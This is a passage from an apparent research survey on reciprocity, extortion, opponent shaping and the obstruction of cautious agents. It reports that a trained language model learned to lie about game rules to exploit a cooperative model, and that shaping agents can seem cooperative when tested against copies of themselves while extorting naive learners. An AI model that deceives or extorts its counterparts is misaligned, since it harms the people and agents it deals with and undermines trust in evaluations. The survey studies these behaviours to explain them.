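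An adversarial partner can also exploit the debt, because it measures what the partner gained and ignores what the agent lost. If the partner gives up 1 point to make the agent lose 3, the partner's gain is −1, so its debt falls under Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule. The lower debt then lets it steal another coin. The outcome-based agent would detect the 3-point loss, but its selfish policy may not help. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that their method has no general guarantee against partners that try to destroy value.

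All three methods have trouble with partners too weak to reciprocate. An outcome-based agent gets lower rewards when its partner cannot catch fish without scaring others away, and it responds as if the partner were greedy. Eccles and colleagues say their method does not apply to asymmetric games, because imitators use the same estimates to judge both sides' actions. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat could expect only what a weak partner can do if designers trained its cooperative policy with the partner's real abilities, but a capable partner would then have a reason to feign weakness.

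### Punishment as a harm

Reciprocity requires a considerate agent to do things it would otherwise count as harmful side effects. In the coin example, the 46 steps of punishment lower the two players' combined score by 9.2 points. Each theft lowers it by only 1 point, because the thief gains 1 and the victim loses 2. An agent that counts both scores equally should therefore punish only if it expects to prevent at least ten thefts. If its partner cannot learn or has nearly finished playing, the punishment does more harm than good.

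If an agent decides each case on its merits, a partner that understands the calculation can steal whenever punishment would no longer be worthwhile. The agent can deter such thefts by committing in advance to punish them, but it will then sometimes have to cause harm that it can see will achieve nothing.

The harm done by punishment depends partly on the selfish policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent pursues its own reward while punishing, so any harm to the partner is a by-product. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, made the harm deliberate. Their agent estimates its partner's prospects by applying its own value estimates from the partner's position. It adds a multiple of that estimate to its own prospects when cooperating and subtracts a multiple when punishing, so the partner's caring coefficient is negative during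 punishment. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent could induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected. But the agent would also try to harm anyone it blamed by mistake.

Punishing a selfish agent may also hurt bystanders. In Cleanup, when a cleaner responds to a free-rider by stopping work, the other players suffer too. Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players, where the agent knows whom to blame and can direct the punishment at that player. A robot chef that left the kitchen dirty to punish an inconsiderate cook would harm whoever used the kitchen next, and the harm could be serious if that person was allergic to peanuts and the mess contained traces of them.

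One reply is that an agent can withdraw help without inflicting harm. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in many economic settings the safe response to a defector is to stop trading with it. The agent can refuse further favours and still give weight to the defector's interests. This fits the no-negative-change version of the considerate reward, under which an agent can stop bringing materials to the next worker in the workshop without penalty, but is penalised for breaking the worker's tools.

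Refusing to help someone deters them only if they need the help. Suppose a robot chef saves a cook 2 points of work a day, and the cook can gain 12 points by taking someone else's food. Refusing to help the cook would cancel that gain after six days. If the robot also spoiled the cook's meals, taking away another 4 points a day, the gain would be cancelled after two days. If the cook is leaving in five days, refusing help takes away only 10 points, so the cook still gains from the theft and only the harsher punishment could deter it.

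In the Coin Game, an agent that refuses to do harm cannot punish its partner. Cooperating means only leaving the partner's coins alone, so the agent gives no help that it could withdraw, and it can retaliate only by stealing. A selfish partner could therefore keep taking coins, as it did when it earned 109 points against the unconditional cooperator.

Withdrawing help does less damage than active punishment when the blame is mistaken. If the cook did not take the food, they lose 4 points from two days without help, compared with 12 if the robot had also spoiled their meals. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe the same trade-off in setting α, since a higher value makes the partner lose more by defecting but also makes false accusations more harmful.

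## Shaping a learning opponent, and being extorted by one

Reciprocity works on partners that adapt, because they learn that cooperating brings them greater rewards. A selfish agent that can control which of its partner's habits are rewarded can use the same kind of influence to teach the partner to accept a poor share of what they earn together.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

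In game theory, an extortion strategy is one to which the other player's best reply gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains. Researchers generally assumed that no simple strategy could do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, until Press and Dyson (2012) described a family of strategies that do in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*.

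The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, which can end in four ways, and chooses a probability of cooperating after each. Some choices of these probabilities keep the two players' average scores in a long game on the same straight line, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because of a step in their proof, which expresses a weighted sum of the two scores, plus a constant, using a determinant, a number calculated from a square table. One column of the table depends only on the extortioner's probabilities, and another contains only payoffs. If the extortioner chooses probabilities that make these columns match, the determinant is zero, and so the sum is zero whatever strategy the partner uses.

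With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner enforces the line

s_E − 1 = χ · (s_V − 1)

where s_E is the extortioner's average score, s_V is the victim's, and 1 is what each would get from mutual defection. The number χ is the extortion factor. If it is 3, the extortioner gains three points over mutual defection for every point the victim gains. Press and Dyson give these probabilities for one such strategy:

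| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

A victim who always defects soon brings both players down to 1 point per round. One who cooperates at random half the time gets 1.52, while the extortioner gets 2.56. One who always cooperates gets 1.91, the most any strategy can earn against this extortioner, who gets 3.73. The extortioner cooperates with this last victim in 7 rounds out of 11, often enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Remembering more of the game does not help the victim. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who remembers only one round, every longer-memory strategy gives the same result as some one-round-memory strategy.

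The extortioner has to leave the victim some gain from cooperating. As the factor rises without limit, the extortioner's best possible score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls toward 1, a score that gives the victim no reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson also simulated a victim that learned by making small changes that raised its own score. With an extortion factor of 5, all ten versions of this learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94. Press and Dyson had no proof that every learner would do this, but their other simulations gave the same result.

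A victim that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. When the extortion factor is 3, refusal lowers the victim's score by 0.91 points per round and the extortioner's by 2.73, so the extortioner may well give in first. Tit-for-tat refuses automatically. It forces both players' long-run scores to be equal, and the extortioner's strategy allows equal scores only at 1 each. But refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer monitors the results.

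Concern for others makes refusal harder. A victim that gives the extortioner's score half the weight of its own values the loss from refusing at 2.27 points, which is its own loss of 0.91 plus half the extortioner's loss of 2.73. An extortioner that knows this can expect such a victim to give in sooner than a selfish victim would.

People also give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. The extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and the subjects knew that their opponent was a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits Press and Dyson's analysis, since a person has little reason to resist a program whose strategy is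 fixed.

### Generous strategies

The same mathematics produces strategies that favour the partner. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a version of the game in which a cooperator gives something up so that the partner gains more. If a cooperator gives up 1 point and the partner gains 3, mutual cooperation earns each player 2, mutual defection earns each 0, a lone cooperator gets −1 and a lone defector gets 3.

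An extortioner measures gains from mutual defection, whereas a generous player measures losses from mutual cooperation. It enforces

2 − s_G = g · (2 − s_P)

where s_G is its own score, s_P is its partner's, and g is greater than 1. If g is 1.5, the generous player loses 1.5 points for every point its partner falls short of 2. A partner who always defects gets 0.55 and leaves the generous player with −0.18. The partner would have earned 2 by cooperating, so full cooperation is again the best reply, and this time both players get the full benefit.

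When this generous player meets an extortioner with a factor of 3, the only scores that satisfy both lines are 0.86 for the extortioner and 0.29 for the generous player. The extortioner wins the match, but two generous players would have earned 2 each, and two extortioners nothing. In a large population, generosity therefore earns more than extortion, both against generous players (2 versus 0.86) and against extortioners (0.29 versus 0). With only two players, success depends only on who wins the match. Accordingly, Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion succeeds only in very small populations.

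They also found that when payoffs have only a weak effect on who reproduces, a generous zero-determinant strategy can resist every possible rival only if g is no more than (2N − 1)/(N + 1) in a population of N. For 100 players the limit is 1.97, so a player that loses more than about two points for each point its partner loses is vulnerable to replacement.

### Steering how another agent learns

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by algebra. An agent can also learn to influence other learning agents by choosing actions for their effect on what those agents will learn to do. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

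Shaping is easiest against a naive learner, which treats everyone else as a fixed part of its environment and keeps adjusting its policy to raise its own reward. Two naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced an alternative called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its own settings θ₁ to raise its value V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking the other player's settings θ₂ as given. LOLA instead tries to raise

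V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the other player to make in its next learning step. Since that change depends on θ₁, LOLA can favour conduct that makes the other player learn something useful to it. Two LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, which nobody had programmed into them.

LOLA gives no weight to the other player's reward, and in some games it bullies its opponent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi et al., 2022) tested it in a game of Chicken where a driver who goes straight gains 1 point from one who swerves, and both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA learned to go straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve. Against a naive learner, it scored 0.94 points and its opponent scored −0.97. But when two LOLA agents met, each assumed that the other was a naive learner who would give way, and they averaged −85.96.

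LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead and requires information about how its opponent learns. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, removes both limits. It treats the whole learning process as a game in which each move is the choice of a policy for one full episode. After each episode, the opponent learns in its usual way and M-FOS picks its next policy to maximize its total reward over 100 episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS had access to the opponent's current policy but did not need information about the opponent's learning method or rewards.

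M-FOS played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator scored −3 and the defector 0. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. The learner adjusted too slowly to keep up. It would have averaged at least −2 by always defecting, so adapting to M-FOS left it worse off.

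Lu and colleagues also built a faster-learning opponent, which had access to M-FOS's next policy and could compute a nearly perfect reply before each episode. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, by learning a close approximation of Press and Dyson's extortion. It also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. When M-FOS was trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method, it and LOLA cooperated and scored about −1 each.

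Two M-FOS agents that trained together also learned something close to tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. An agent like this can therefore look cooperative when its developers test it against copies of itself, yet extort naive learners.

Later work found the same tendency. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that every shaping method it tested against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned extortion-like policies. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language model learned to shape another in the same game. Two naive models playing each other earned 1 point each per round through mutual defection, but a naive model facing the shaper earned only 0.1.

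### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, looked for a simpler method and found that LOLA and a successor were already using it implicitly. It starts from the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action turns out than the agent's average from the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t with

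A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier times k] · A₂(t)

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage and A₂ is its partner's. The sum in square brackets measures how well the agent has done lately, with older rounds counting for less because the discount γ is below 1. The number β sets the strength of the added term.

The sign of that sum decides how the agent treats its partner. Take β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a single earlier round. If the agent did 2 points better than average in that round, the sum is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the partner's advantage gets a weight of 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62. If the agent did 2 points worse than average, the weight is −1.62. Suppose the agent can now either help its partner, losing 1 point while the partner gains 2, or harm it, gaining 1 point while the partner loses 2:

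| | Agent has lately done well | Agent has lately done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Help the partner | −1 + 3.24 = 2.24 | −1 − 3.24 = −4.24 |
| Harm the partner | 1 − 3.24 = −2.24 | 1 + 3.24 = 4.24 |

The agent learns to help after doing well, even though helping lowers its own score, and to harm after doing badly. The weight works like a caring coefficient that changes sign with experience, which lets the agent do something in the prisoner's dilemma that no fixed coefficient allows. The weight applies only during training, and afterward the agent follows the policy it has learned.

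The method assumes that the partner tries to maximise its own reward and tends to choose the actions it values most. If the agent helps the partner after doing well itself, the actions by which the partner contributed to that success become more valuable to the partner, so it repeats them more often. Duque and colleagues' agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, without reciprocity being programmed in by hand.

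Duque and colleagues also ran a seven-player test in Commons Harvest, a version of the Harvest game. Five copies of their agent played with two agents trained to exploit others. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.94.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

Piche and colleagues applied the method to language models. LOLA would have been impractical, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, and even the small models they used had billions. They used three two-player games of ten rounds each.

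The repeated prisoner's dilemma had the standard payoffs, but the prompts called the moves A and B and never named the game, in case the models had read about it. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both can see all the values. The players simultaneously state how much they want. If their demands exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its demand.

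Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide but adds private information and conversation. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message before they make their demands. If both demand every coin, they get five each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If they give all the coins to the winner, that player gets 100 points and the other gets none. The winner varies from round to round, so players who keep to this arrangement average 50.

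Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which models play against themselves and each learns from its own reward. This produced greedy agents in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first scored higher than constant defection would, then gradually fell to that level. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved for a while before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and became greedy without learning to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models were honest about their hands but demanded all the coins.

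Training against a cooperative partner also taught a model to lie. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, which had fixed settings and a low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in their rewards kept growing. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for less. In one exchange, its reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not consider whether its partner was deceiving it. The same approach worked against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, although Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

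GPT-OSS-120B made a mistake about the rules, which mattered because of how it treated its partner. A player that cares only about its immediate payoff demands all ten coins whatever hand it holds, so it gains nothing by knowing who values them more. The lie works on a player that wants the coins to go to whoever values them most. If such a player holds rock and gives up all ten, the liar gains 10 points from coins that would have been worth 100 to the player who gave them up.

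Next, Piche and colleagues trained Qwen models with Advantage Alignment. The table compares these models with greedy agents and unconditional cooperators, giving the average score per round of the first agent named and then the second:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
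| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The cooperators in Trust-and-Split learned to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, so they are considerate agents that weight the two equally. Two cooperators playing together earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum. With a greedy partner, a cooperator earned 17.5. The partner earned only 0.7 points more than it would have by cooperating, so most of the cooperator's loss benefited neither player.

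Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in the first round, lost that round, and then defected. Greedy agents also did poorly against them. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agent got 30.0, while an Advantage Alignment agent in its place got 41.6. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish model against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other games.

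In the last row of the table, however, Advantage Alignment agents took more than their share from unconditional cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperator's 102.7 in Split No-Comm. Training had made the agents hard to exploit but not considerate, since they cooperated with partners who could retaliate but took advantage of those who would not.

The training was also unreliable. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight runs settled into greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, all three attempts broke down and the model produced malformed text. The agents also became greedy if β, the strength of the added term, was too small, but if it was too large, they could increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

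These experiments covered three small two-player games, and the opponents were either greedy or learning to raise their own reward. None was a long-term shaper like M-FOS. The Advantage Alignment agents also had fixed policies when tested against a new learner, so the learner could not have steered their learning. An agent with a fixed policy can't be shaped, but it can still be exploited. GPT-OSS-120B was also fixed, and its opponent learned the best way to exploit it. Nobody has shown in these games what would happen to an Advantage Alignment agent that kept learning while playing against a shaper.

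Training with Advantage Alignment also requires the opponent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A developer who trains an agent against copies of itself has this information. A developer who wants to train against another company's purchasing agent would have to estimate that agent's rewards, and the other company might gain by misleading the developer. Once trained, the agent can play without access to other agents' rewards.

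## Blocking an agent that will not cause harm

An opponent can stop an agent that avoids side effects in a single move, by making it impossible for the agent to do its task without causing harm. The agent will then choose to do nothing. Extortion takes many rounds, because the extortioner has to teach its victim which choices are rewarded.

### How much disruption stops a task

Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel, and its side-effect penalty is β = 4 points per unit of deviation from the baseline. Someone lines up vases across every route to the door, so that even the most careful route causes a deviation of 3. Delivering the parcel is now worth 10 − 4 × 3 = −2 and standing still is worth 0, so the robot stands still.

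The opponent has to obstruct every route, because the robot takes the one with the smallest deviation. If one route had a deviation of only 2, delivery would be worth 2 and the robot would go that way. To block a task worth R, the opponent must therefore raise the smallest available deviation above R/β:

| β | Deviation needed to block a task worth 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 10 |
| 2 | more than 5 |
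| 4 | more than 2.5 |
| 8 | more than 1.25 |

A designer who raises the penalty β to protect the vases also makes the robot easier to stop, because doubling β halves the disruption an opponent needs.

A common-sense way of choosing β makes this worse. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight on future tasks as high as they could while still letting the agent complete its current task. Suppose a designer applies that rule to a task worth 10 that unavoidably causes a deviation of 2. The task remains worthwhile as long as β is below 5, so the designer picks 4.9. The robot's margin is then 0.2 points, and an opponent can stop it by adding a deviation of 0.05. With a β of 2, the opponent would have to add more than 3.

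### Baselines and the value of doing nothing

An inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, does not help against the row of vases, because they would have stayed whole if the robot had stood still. But it does remove another way to stop the robot. Suppose the designer instead measures deviation from the starting state, and an opponent begins carrying off objects that the robot could guard. The robot gets −2 if it delivers the parcel while the opponent causes a deviation of 3, and 0 if it abandons the parcel to guard the objects, so it guards them. With the inaction baseline, the robot is not penalized for the losses, because they would have happened anyway, so it delivers the parcel and gets 10.

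Some methods recompute the inaction baseline at every step. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that opens a door to go to a shop, after which the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The same flaw would make a moving vehicle hard to block. If someone steps in front of a rolling cart, and "doing nothing" means leaving the motor alone, the collision is the default and the cart has no reason to brake. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning instead. A cart built that way would brake, so anyone could stop it by stepping in front of it.

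The calculation also assumes that standing still is worth 0. If the robot loses 100 points for failing its task, as the locked-out agent did in the workshop, an opponent has to cause a deviation of more than 27.5 to stop it when β is 4. But the robot would then accept eleven times as much damage as before, whether or not an opponent had arranged it. A small penalty for each step of delay is less drastic. At one point per step, the robot prefers waiting to breaking the vases if it expects the way to clear within 12 steps, but it would still drive through them if it expected a longer wait.

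Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent with the no-negative-change version of the considerate reward might also cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. For example, it could squeeze past someone sitting in the factory doorway and compensate them by fetching their wood, but this would give people a reason to sit in doorways.

Neither group designed its method to handle a blocker. Better evidence on deliberate obstruction comes from machines that share space with people.

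### Crossing in front of a car that always stops

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) treats a crosswalk as a game of chicken. A pedestrian does best by crossing at once while the car gives way, loses some time by waiting, and does worst if hit. The driver also wants to go first and to avoid a collision. Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians today usually yield even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

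A car that reliably stops removes that risk. Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian t seconds, a collision is as bad as losing C seconds, and the car fails to stop with probability p. Crossing is worthwhile if p is below t/(t + C). If t is 10 and C is a million, the pedestrian should wait unless the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. If p is 0, crossing is worthwhile even if it saves only one second.

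Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will cross at will wherever cars have room to brake, and that driverless cars will be slow in dense city centres. He compares the passenger's experience to driving down a street "filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. He also expects cars to exploit each other by cutting in front of vehicles that are sure to brake. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes another of his scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because a human driver still has the advantage at crosswalks.

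He was more cautious in an interview for The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016). He said some people would let the cars through, and the cars would be slower in cities but still viable. Not all of the lost time would be due to exploitation, because some pedestrians would only be using a legal right of way that they had been too afraid of drivers to use. A pedestrian who steps out in the middle of a block because the car is bound to brake is exploiting its caution and delaying its passengers.

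Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, assign payoffs to a similar game between a car and a cyclist at a crossing. When the car is driverless, the cyclist gets 20 for riding across while the car stops, 5 for waiting while the car drives on, 3 if both wait, and −500 in a collision. Because they chose the car's payoffs to make stopping its best option whatever the cyclist does, the cyclist always rides. In their simulations, collisions still became rarer as the share of driverless cars grew, so cyclists and pedestrians can take advantage of these cars and be safer at the same time.

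### Making the car less predictable

The outcome is very different in Michieli and Badia's game when the driver is human and might not stop. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, the driver goes ahead in only 7 of 261 encounters, or about 2.7%, but that is enough to make the cyclist wait about 94% of the time. They collide in about one of every 590 encounters, a rate no city would accept. That rate depends on payoffs the researchers chose, and a heavier penalty for collisions would lower it.

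Charles Fox and colleagues developed a more detailed model called Sequential Chicken. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point in a series of turns, and on each turn both choose whether to move one square or two. Both lose time if they are delayed, and both lose much more if they crash. In the solution, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. As soon as only one yields, the contest ends and the other goes first.

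Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review this work as an answer to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot that always gives way makes no progress through a crowd. A car following the model's solution would make progress by sometimes refusing to yield, and in a small share of cases it would hit someone. Camara and Fox call this undesirable and unethical, and warn that the law might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as murder. Even a tiny risk per crossing adds up across a fleet. If a fleet had a million contested crossings a day, one pedestrian in ten still stepped out, and the cars failed to stop for 1 in 100,000 of those pedestrians, the fleet would hit about one person a day.

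They therefore look for milder penalties that a car could impose more often. They mention horns and jets of water as options under debate, but prefer having the car come close enough to make the pedestrian uncomfortable. However, the car has to impose a milder penalty more often to deter pedestrians. If the discomfort is as bad as losing 3 seconds and crossing saves 10 seconds, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 10/13, so the car would have to refuse to yield in more than three quarters of encounters. Driving that close to people also leaves less room for a sensor error or a stumble.

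In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) ran the first test of the model with a real vehicle. They asked 27 people to cross 20 times each in front of a small driverless car. Ethics rules required that nobody be hurt, so the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the participants walked in tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. Soni and Fox recorded 572 moments when the car and a pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them and the car in 43%.

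This split is weak evidence of who has the advantage, because the experimenter adjusted the car's starting distance to produce close contests. The car started closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one the car won. Soni and Fox also did not compare their car with one that always yields. Their more informative result is that people became more likely to yield as they approached the collision point, much as the model predicts, until they were within about a metre of it.

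The best-fitting penalty for a collision was only 3 seconds, although Soni and Fox would expect people to value avoiding a real one at millions of seconds. An earlier laboratory study of pairs of people walking towards each other also gave about 3 seconds, while virtual reality experiments in which a simulated car could hit the participant gave an almost unlimited value. Soni and Fox suggest that participants were avoiding closeness as well as collisions, and that they trusted the operator to step in. The three participants who forced an emergency stop all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

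### Waymo's more assertive taxis

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has already made its cars yield less readily. Its senior director of product management, Chris Ludwick, says in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He says this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk.

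A hesitant car holds up traffic even if nobody is trying to stop it, so the disruption Ludwick describes does not require an exploiter. The change is therefore better evidence that constant yielding disrupts traffic than that pedestrians abuse it. It also illustrates why "doing nothing" is a poor baseline for a car, because a car that stops in a traffic lane gets in the way of others.

Reports of the new driving style also describe behavior outside contested crossings. electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists illegal U-turns and cars that slow at stop signs without stopping. WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a broadcast of a National Public Radio interview, adds abrupt lane changes and attributes all of this behavior to the new programming. These are individual sightings and don't show whether collisions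 have become more common.

### Children who block robots

The clearest field evidence of deliberate blocking comes from a shopping complex in Osaka, where researchers sent out a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they did not, it went the other way. Children blocked it on purpose, particularly when in groups without an adult, and some kicked and punched it.

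A robot that turns round whenever someone stands in its way lets that person choose its direction. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić and colleagues (2015) tried to have the robot leave before anyone blocked it. They built a statistical model of when abuse occurs and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move to predict abuse. This reduced the abuse in a real shopping complex.

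Leaving early may also prevent more serious abuse. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* describes how nine children approached a robot and then progressed from mild to physical to severe abuse. But all nine had committed serious abuse, so their histories can't show how many children would have stopped at an earlier stage.

The escape rule protects the robot better than it protects the robot's task. If a robot delivering a parcel to a shop flees from children outside, the parcel is not delivered, and the children have blocked the robot without touching it. The robot may also avoid children who only want to look at it or who need its help. But unlike an assertive car, it puts nobody at risk.

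### Other remedies

The simplest remedy is to lower the penalty. At a β of 1, the delivery robot breaks the vases that stopped it at a β of 4, because delivery is worth 10 − 3 = 7. But it would also break them if their owner had left them there by accident. A designer could keep a high penalty for injuries and a low one for property and inconvenience. Opponents would then have to block the robot with their own bodies, which is riskier for them but still works if they trust it to stop.

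Legal penalties make obstruction less attractive without making the machine less cautious. Michieli and Badia added a fine of 15 for riding or walking across in front of a driverless car. The fine alone would not have deterred a cyclist when the car waited, because riding would still have been worth 20 − 15 = 5, compared with 3 for waiting. They also raised the cyclist's payoffs for waiting from 3 and 5 to 15 and 18, and changed the car's payoffs so that driving on had the higher payoff if the cyclist waited. Only after these changes was the sole equilibrium for the cyclist to wait and the car to go.

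With the original payoffs for waiting, the fine would have to be more than 17, even if every offender paid it. If the police caught one in ten, it would have to be more than 170. Millard-Ball lists stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, fences, and the removal of crosswalks as possible responses. These measures reduce safety little as long as the cars keep braking for people who break the rules, but they take space and freedom from every pedestrian to restrain a few. They also do little about young children, who would not be fined.

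The agent can also call a human. If a call takes time worth 3 points and the person who answers can have the vases moved, the blocked delivery is worth 7 points again. A call only helps if the person can do something about the obstruction. Robovie had a remote operator when the children blocked it, and the emergency operator in Soni and Fox's experiment made some participants bolder. An opponent who blocks many robots at once can also overwhelm the people who answer their calls. A hurried operator with a poor camera view may then order forward a robot that was right to stop.

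The most direct way to prevent this blocking is to have the agent ignore harm that someone else set up. If the opponent owns the vases and put them in the way, the robot counts their loss as zero, delivery is worth 10 again, and the vases no longer stop it. But the robot would also break a neighbour's vases if an opponent lined them up, so anyone who wanted them broken could get the robot to do it.

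A narrower rule would exempt only damage to the blocker's own property and keep the full penalty for injuries and for losses to third parties. If two of the three units of deviation come from the blocker's vases and one from a neighbour's, delivery is worth 10 − 4 = 6, and the robot goes ahead. To apply the rule, the robot has to know who owns the vases and who put them there. Owners can be compensated if it makes a mistake about property, but a robot that misjudges why someone is lying in its path may run over a person who has collapsed. The exemption can't safely extend to people, so someone willing to sit in a doorway can still block the robot until a human arrives.

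## Threats against what a considerate agent cares about

A threat is a commitment to do harm, at some loss to oneself, unless another party meets a demand. For example, a worker is making a threat if he says he will throw away the workshop key unless the considerate agent makes him a box, because he gains nothing by throwing the key away. Someone who blocks a robot, by contrast, may not want anything from it.

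Hard bargaining and warnings can sound like threats. If the worker won't lend his own hammer for less than 10 points, he is bargaining hard, because turning him down leaves the agent no worse off than if they had never met. If the cold makes him ill and he says he will go home unless the agent shuts the door, he is giving a warning, because he would leave for his own sake even if he had no hope of changing the agent's mind. Other cases are harder to classify. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless it gets a higher price is bargaining if it has a better buyer, but is making a threat if it would lose by stopping, and the customer may not know which.

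### How concern for others widens the target

Suppose a threatener demands payment from an agent and says it will otherwise harm a stranger, who would lose 100 points. If the agent refuses, there is a 0.2 chance that the threatener carries out the threat. An agent with a caring coefficient of 1 for the stranger values refusal at −0.2 × 100 = −20, so it will pay up to 20 points. A selfish agent will pay nothing. In general, a considerate agent will pay up to w × p × H, where w is its caring coefficient for the victim, p is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat after a refusal, and H is the harm to the victim.

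The threatener can also pick the least protected person the agent cares about, or threaten many people at once. With ten strangers at risk, the agent will pay up to 200.

The agent will give up even more if it also cares about the threatener. If it gives the threatener's gains half the weight of its own, each point it hands over counts as a net loss of only half a point. The most it will hand over to protect one stranger then rises from 20 points to 40, ignoring what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If it gives everyone equal weight, it will hand over whatever it has, just as a buyer's agent that cares equally about the seller has no reason to haggle.

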